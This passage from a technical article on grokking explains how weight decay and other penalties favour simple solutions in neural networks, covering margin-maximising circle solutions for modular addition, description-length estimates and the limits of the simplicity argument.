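Whether a network has become simpler also depends on how simplicity is measured. In the squaring network, Mehendale and Chopra deleted the weakest directions of the first weight matrix until test accuracy suffered. The network needed about 119 of its 128 directions just before the jump, but only 65 by step 20,000. To keep its scores within 10% of their original values, however, it needed 122 at both times. The network only looked simpler, because its margin had grown and the scores could change more before any answer changed. The transformers did become simpler by this stricter test, going from 27–53 directions per matrix to 9–14.

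Clauw and colleagues measured the information that neurons carry only in combination. This information fell as test accuracy rose, which they interpret as compression.

#### Measuring description length

DeMoss and colleagues estimated a network's description length by rounding its weights, replacing its matrices with lower-rank versions and compressing the result with an ordinary file compressor. They kept the smallest compressed version whose training loss differed from the original network's by less than 1. Without the rounding and rank reduction, the file size barely changed during training, because random leftovers from the starting weights take up most of the file.

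On four modular operations with p = 113, the estimate rose while regularised networks memorised and fell while they generalised. Networks without regularisation did not generalise, and their estimates generally stayed high.

A tolerance of 1 is generous, since it allows the typical probability of the right answer to drop from nearly 100% to 37%, but the pattern also held at other tolerances. A more serious concern is that rounding alone did not reveal the pattern in the addition and subtraction networks trained with ordinary weight decay, so the file size is partly a measure of rank. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* raises a more general objection, that nobody can compute the shortest possible description and that file compression is a doubtful substitute. A compressed file gives an upper limit on the shortest length, but a fall in that limit doesn't prove that the shortest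 length is falling.

### How a penalty on size leads to few nonzero parts

Weight decay penalises large weights and takes no account of structure. It can still produce structure, because networks multiply weights together.

Suppose a feature's effect on the output depends only on the product c = uv of two weights, as it does when a signal passes through two layers in turn. Many pairs give the same product, and as the earlier example of 4 × 0.25 and 1 × 1 showed, their squared weights can add up to very different totals. Since a square is never negative,

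$$(|u|-|v|)^2\ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u^2+v^2\ \ge\ 2|uv|$$

and the two sides are equal when u and v have the same size. The cheapest way to obtain c therefore costs 2|c|. As Gning and Dohmatob note for their model, a penalty on the squares of the two weights acts like a penalty on the absolute value of their product, known as an L1 penalty.

The difference matters when several features could explain the same data. For example, a model might have two features and one training example, whose inputs are 2 and 1 and whose answer is 2. The model fits the example whenever 2c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> = 2.

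| c<sub>1</sub> | c<sub>2</sub> | Cost with one weight per feature, c<sub>1</sub>² + c<sub>2</sub>² | Cost with two weights per feature, 2\|c<sub>1</sub>\| + 2\|c<sub>2</sub>\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The fit with the smallest penalty uses both features when each has one weight, but only the first feature when each has two. Raising c<sub>2</sub> from its top-row value of 0 to 0.01 lets c<sub>1</sub> fall by 0.005. With one weight per feature, the fall in c<sub>1</sub> reduces the penalty by about 0.01, while the rise in c<sub>2</sub> adds only 0.0001. With two weights per feature, the fall in c<sub>1</sub> reduces the penalty by 0.01, but the rise in c<sub>2</sub> adds 0.02, so c<sub>2</sub> stays at zero.

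An absolute-value penalty does not always produce zeros. If both inputs were 1, every pair of positive weights that gave the right answer would have the same penalty. The penalty removes a feature only when another feature can make the same contribution with a smaller weight.

A similar inequality holds for matrices. If only the product AB of two weight matrices matters, then

$$\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\ \ge\ 2\sum_i\sigma_i(AB)$$

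where the left side adds up all the squared weights. The sum of the singular values on the right is the nuclear norm, and penalising it favours a product with few nonzero singular values, meaning one of low rank. This applies directly only when no activation function lies between the two matrices.

Weight decay can also limit a fall in rank instead of causing one. In Mehendale and Chopra's squaring network, effective rank fell by 14.9% late in training without weight decay, but by only 0.5% at λ = 0.1. The rank fell because the larger half of the singular values kept growing while the smaller half did not, and weight decay restrained that growth.

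### Why a large margin leads to circles

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that the circle solution has the largest possible margin for its norm in one kind of network. It has two layers and squaring neurons, each of which adds

$$(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$$

to the score of answer c for the inputs a and b. Suppose there are at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the training set is the whole addition table. In every network with the largest margin, each active neuron's three lists of weights are waves of a single shared frequency, and the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave. These are the neurons that add angles on a circle.

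An earlier theorem for cross-entropy loss links regularisation to large margins. As a norm penalty weakens towards zero, the margin of the best solution under that penalty approaches the largest possible for its norm.

Each neuron uses one frequency because three weights are multiplied together. If a neuron puts a share s of its squared norm into one frequency, that frequency can contribute at most an amount proportional to s<sup>3/2</sup> to the average margin. On this scale, a neuron with a single frequency can contribute up to 1, while a neuron split equally between two can contribute only up to 2 × 0.5<sup>3/2</sup> = 0.71, which is 29% less.

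Although each neuron in the largest-margin network is simple, the network as a whole must use every frequency. For p = 97 there are 48. If all have equal strength, the right answer scores 48 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, so no wrong answer comes close. Mehendale and Chopra's squaring networks were similar, with almost all the strength of their first-layer weights spread over about 45 frequencies, whereas their transformers relied on about four.

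The theorem uses an unusual norm, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' individual norms. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its norm, so splitting the same output among more neurons does not increase the total. The proof does not cover ordinary weight decay, which sums squares instead. In experiments with p = 71, almost every squaring neuron trained with the cubic penalty used a single frequency. The prediction also held approximately outside the proof's assumptions, in a ReLU network with an ordinary squared penalty, where the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the squared norm of a neuron's input weights.

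A more serious limit is that the proof uses the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs, so it cannot show that maximising the margin on part of the table leads to the rule. It also does not show that training reaches the best solution, or how long that takes.

#### When a lookup table has the larger margin

Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that fits the whole table with no concentration on particular frequencies. It stores each pair with two neurons, which together add 4uvw to the score of the right answer and nothing to any other pair. If u, v and w have the same size, and the whole network has a norm of 1, the margins are

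$$\text{lookup table: } \frac{2}{3\sqrt3\,n}\qquad\qquad \text{circles: } \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}$$

where n is the number of stored pairs. For p = 97 and the whole table, the lookup table's margin is 0.00004 and the circle solution's is 0.00029, seven times as large. With only 1,000 pairs to store, the lookup table's margin rises to 0.00038 and it wins. The two are equal at about 1,340 pairs, or 14% of the table, and a more economical way of memorising would raise that number. The same preference for large margins can therefore favour either solution, depending on the amount of data, as the theory of circuit efficiency also predicts.

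### Other penalties for other tasks

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, show that penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking, and that weight decay is sometimes the wrong penalty to use. In one experiment, they trained a linear model with 100 weights, only 5 of which should be nonzero, on 30 examples. With a weak L1 penalty, the model fitted the examples early and recovered the true weights much later.

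Weight decay alone could not recover the true weights. When the starting weights were large, the test error dropped abruptly after a long delay, but the model settled on the fit with the smallest norm, which spreads the weights over many inputs. With random inputs, 30 examples determine only 30 of the 100 directions in which the weights can vary, so on average the model misses about 70% of the true weights' squared size. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding".

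Penalising the nuclear norm worked for reconstructing a 10 × 10 table of rank 2 from 70 measurements. On tasks of this kind, an L1 penalty on the entries does not lead to grokking unless the table is also extremely sparse.

Which solutions a penalty favours depends on the model's architecture. Weight decay failed on the sparse problem here because the model had one weight per input. If the model multiplied two weights for each input, weight decay would itself act as an L1 penalty, by the inequality above. Notsawo and colleagues found that deeper linear models could recover sparse or low-rank solutions even without an explicit penalty.

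A simple ReLU network trained on 40% of the addition table for p = 97 grokked with weight decay, an L1 penalty or a nuclear-norm penalty. With the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even though the network generalised. The earlier failures with L1 penalties were in transformers, which is another sign that the architecture matters.

### The argument and its weak points

The explanation has four premises: many solutions fit the training data, the generalising one is simpler, regularisation moves the network towards simpler solutions, and this movement is slow.

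Many solutions exist, but a theoretical lookup table matters only if training can find something like it. Experiments with random answers show that it can for most networks used in grokking research, because networks that memorise random answers could also memorise the true ones. The exception is very small networks, such as those of width 8 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which lacked the capacity to memorise everything.

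The second premise, that the generalising solution is simpler, depends on how simplicity is measured. After Mehendale and Chopra's squaring network generalised, it needed no fewer directions to preserve its scores than a network trained on random answers, which needed 123 of 128. With little data, memorising can also be the simpler solution as measured by norm or margin. A defender of the premise can reply that solutions should be compared on the quantity the penalty acts on, at equal fit and with enough data. Truong and colleagues report a squared norm 7.5 to 28.5 times as large at memorisation as after generalisation, but the norm at memorisation includes leftover weights that store nothing. Varma and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing networks with similar scores.

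Many of the objections concern the third premise. Weight norms sometimes rise as networks generalise, and some networks grok without weight decay (λ = 0). A rising norm does not by itself refute the premise, because an L1 penalty need not reduce the L2 norm, and a network under weight decay can use its weights more efficiently while becoming more confident. Neither explanation accounts for Mehendale and Chopra's squaring network, which grokked after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and 13,400 at λ = 0.1, so something other than weight decay led it to the rule.

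They also tested whether low rank itself drives generalisation, by limiting the rank of a matrix from the start. To do this they wrote the matrix as a product AB, which changes training even without a limit, so they compared each network with one that used the same product at full rank. The transformer's final solution needed only about 13 directions in the matrix leading into its middle layer:

| Rank limit | Generalised | Mean steps, successful runs |
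|---|---|---|
| 128 (no real limit) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

None of the limits that left enough room for the solution made the transformer generalise sooner. Limiting the embedding's rank did worse, and 15 of 20 runs failed. In the squaring network, a nuclear-norm penalty lowered the rank early but delayed the jump from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Small differences mean little with five seeds per setting, but these results are good evidence that low rank by itself does not bring generalisation forward. They are weaker evidence against a general preference for simplicity. A network may need spare directions during training to find a solution that does not use them.

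That regularisation favours simpler solutions does not by itself explain the delay, because a network might still go straight to the simple solution. Notsawo and colleagues extend the earlier explanation of the delay under weight decay to other penalties. They derive a delay proportional to 1/(αβ) for any penalty, where α is the learning rate and β is the penalty's strength.

To show that the penalty reaches its lowest value among perfect fits, their general theorem makes the restrictive assumption that some weights minimise both the training loss and the training loss plus the penalty. For a norm penalty, this is possible only if those weights are all zero, because otherwise shrinking them slightly would lower the combined loss. The predicted scaling still appeared in their experiments on sparse and low-rank problems, so it is a useful approximation.

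### Why should simple mean correct?

The usual argument for favouring simpler solutions is a counting argument. There are few short descriptions, so a network with a short description is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck.

Suppose a network gets at most 90% of the addition table for p = 113 right. The chance that it gets all 2,554 randomly chosen training pairs right is at most 0.9<sup>2554</sup>, or about 10<sup>−117</sup>. Fewer than 10<sup>91</sup> networks can be described in 300 bits or less, so the chance that any of them with at most 90% accuracy fits the whole training set is less than one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

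Real networks are much harder to describe. DeMoss and colleagues used a bound of the same kind,

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K+2\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where K is the description length, n the number of training examples and δ the chance that the bound fails. With 2,554 examples, it guarantees an error below 100% only if the network fits into less than about a kilobyte. None of their networks did, so the bound guaranteed nothing, even for those that had learned the rule perfectly. It supports the general link between simplicity and generalisation without explaining these particular successes.

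The counting argument also requires a fixed way of describing networks. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that description length depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for some wrong rule would give that rule a very short description. One must therefore choose the language before seeing the data. Choosing an architecture and a penalty is a similar decision, because together they determine which rules a network can represent with a low penalty.

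The argument does not guarantee that the true rule is among those that need only small weights. If the answers in the table were random, no short description would fit them, and a network could only memorise them. Modular addition is a favourable case because waves of a single frequency give a large margin relative to their norm. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, by contrast, the true feature is so weak that using it takes larger weights than memorising does, and weight decay can remove that feature.

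The two-feature example shows the same dependence on the task. For the new inputs 0 and 1, the fit with products 1 and 0 predicts 0, while the fit with 0.8 and 0.4 predicts 0.4. An L1 penalty leads to the first prediction and a squared penalty to the second. Both fit the training example equally well, so choosing the right penalty requires knowledge of the task or more data.
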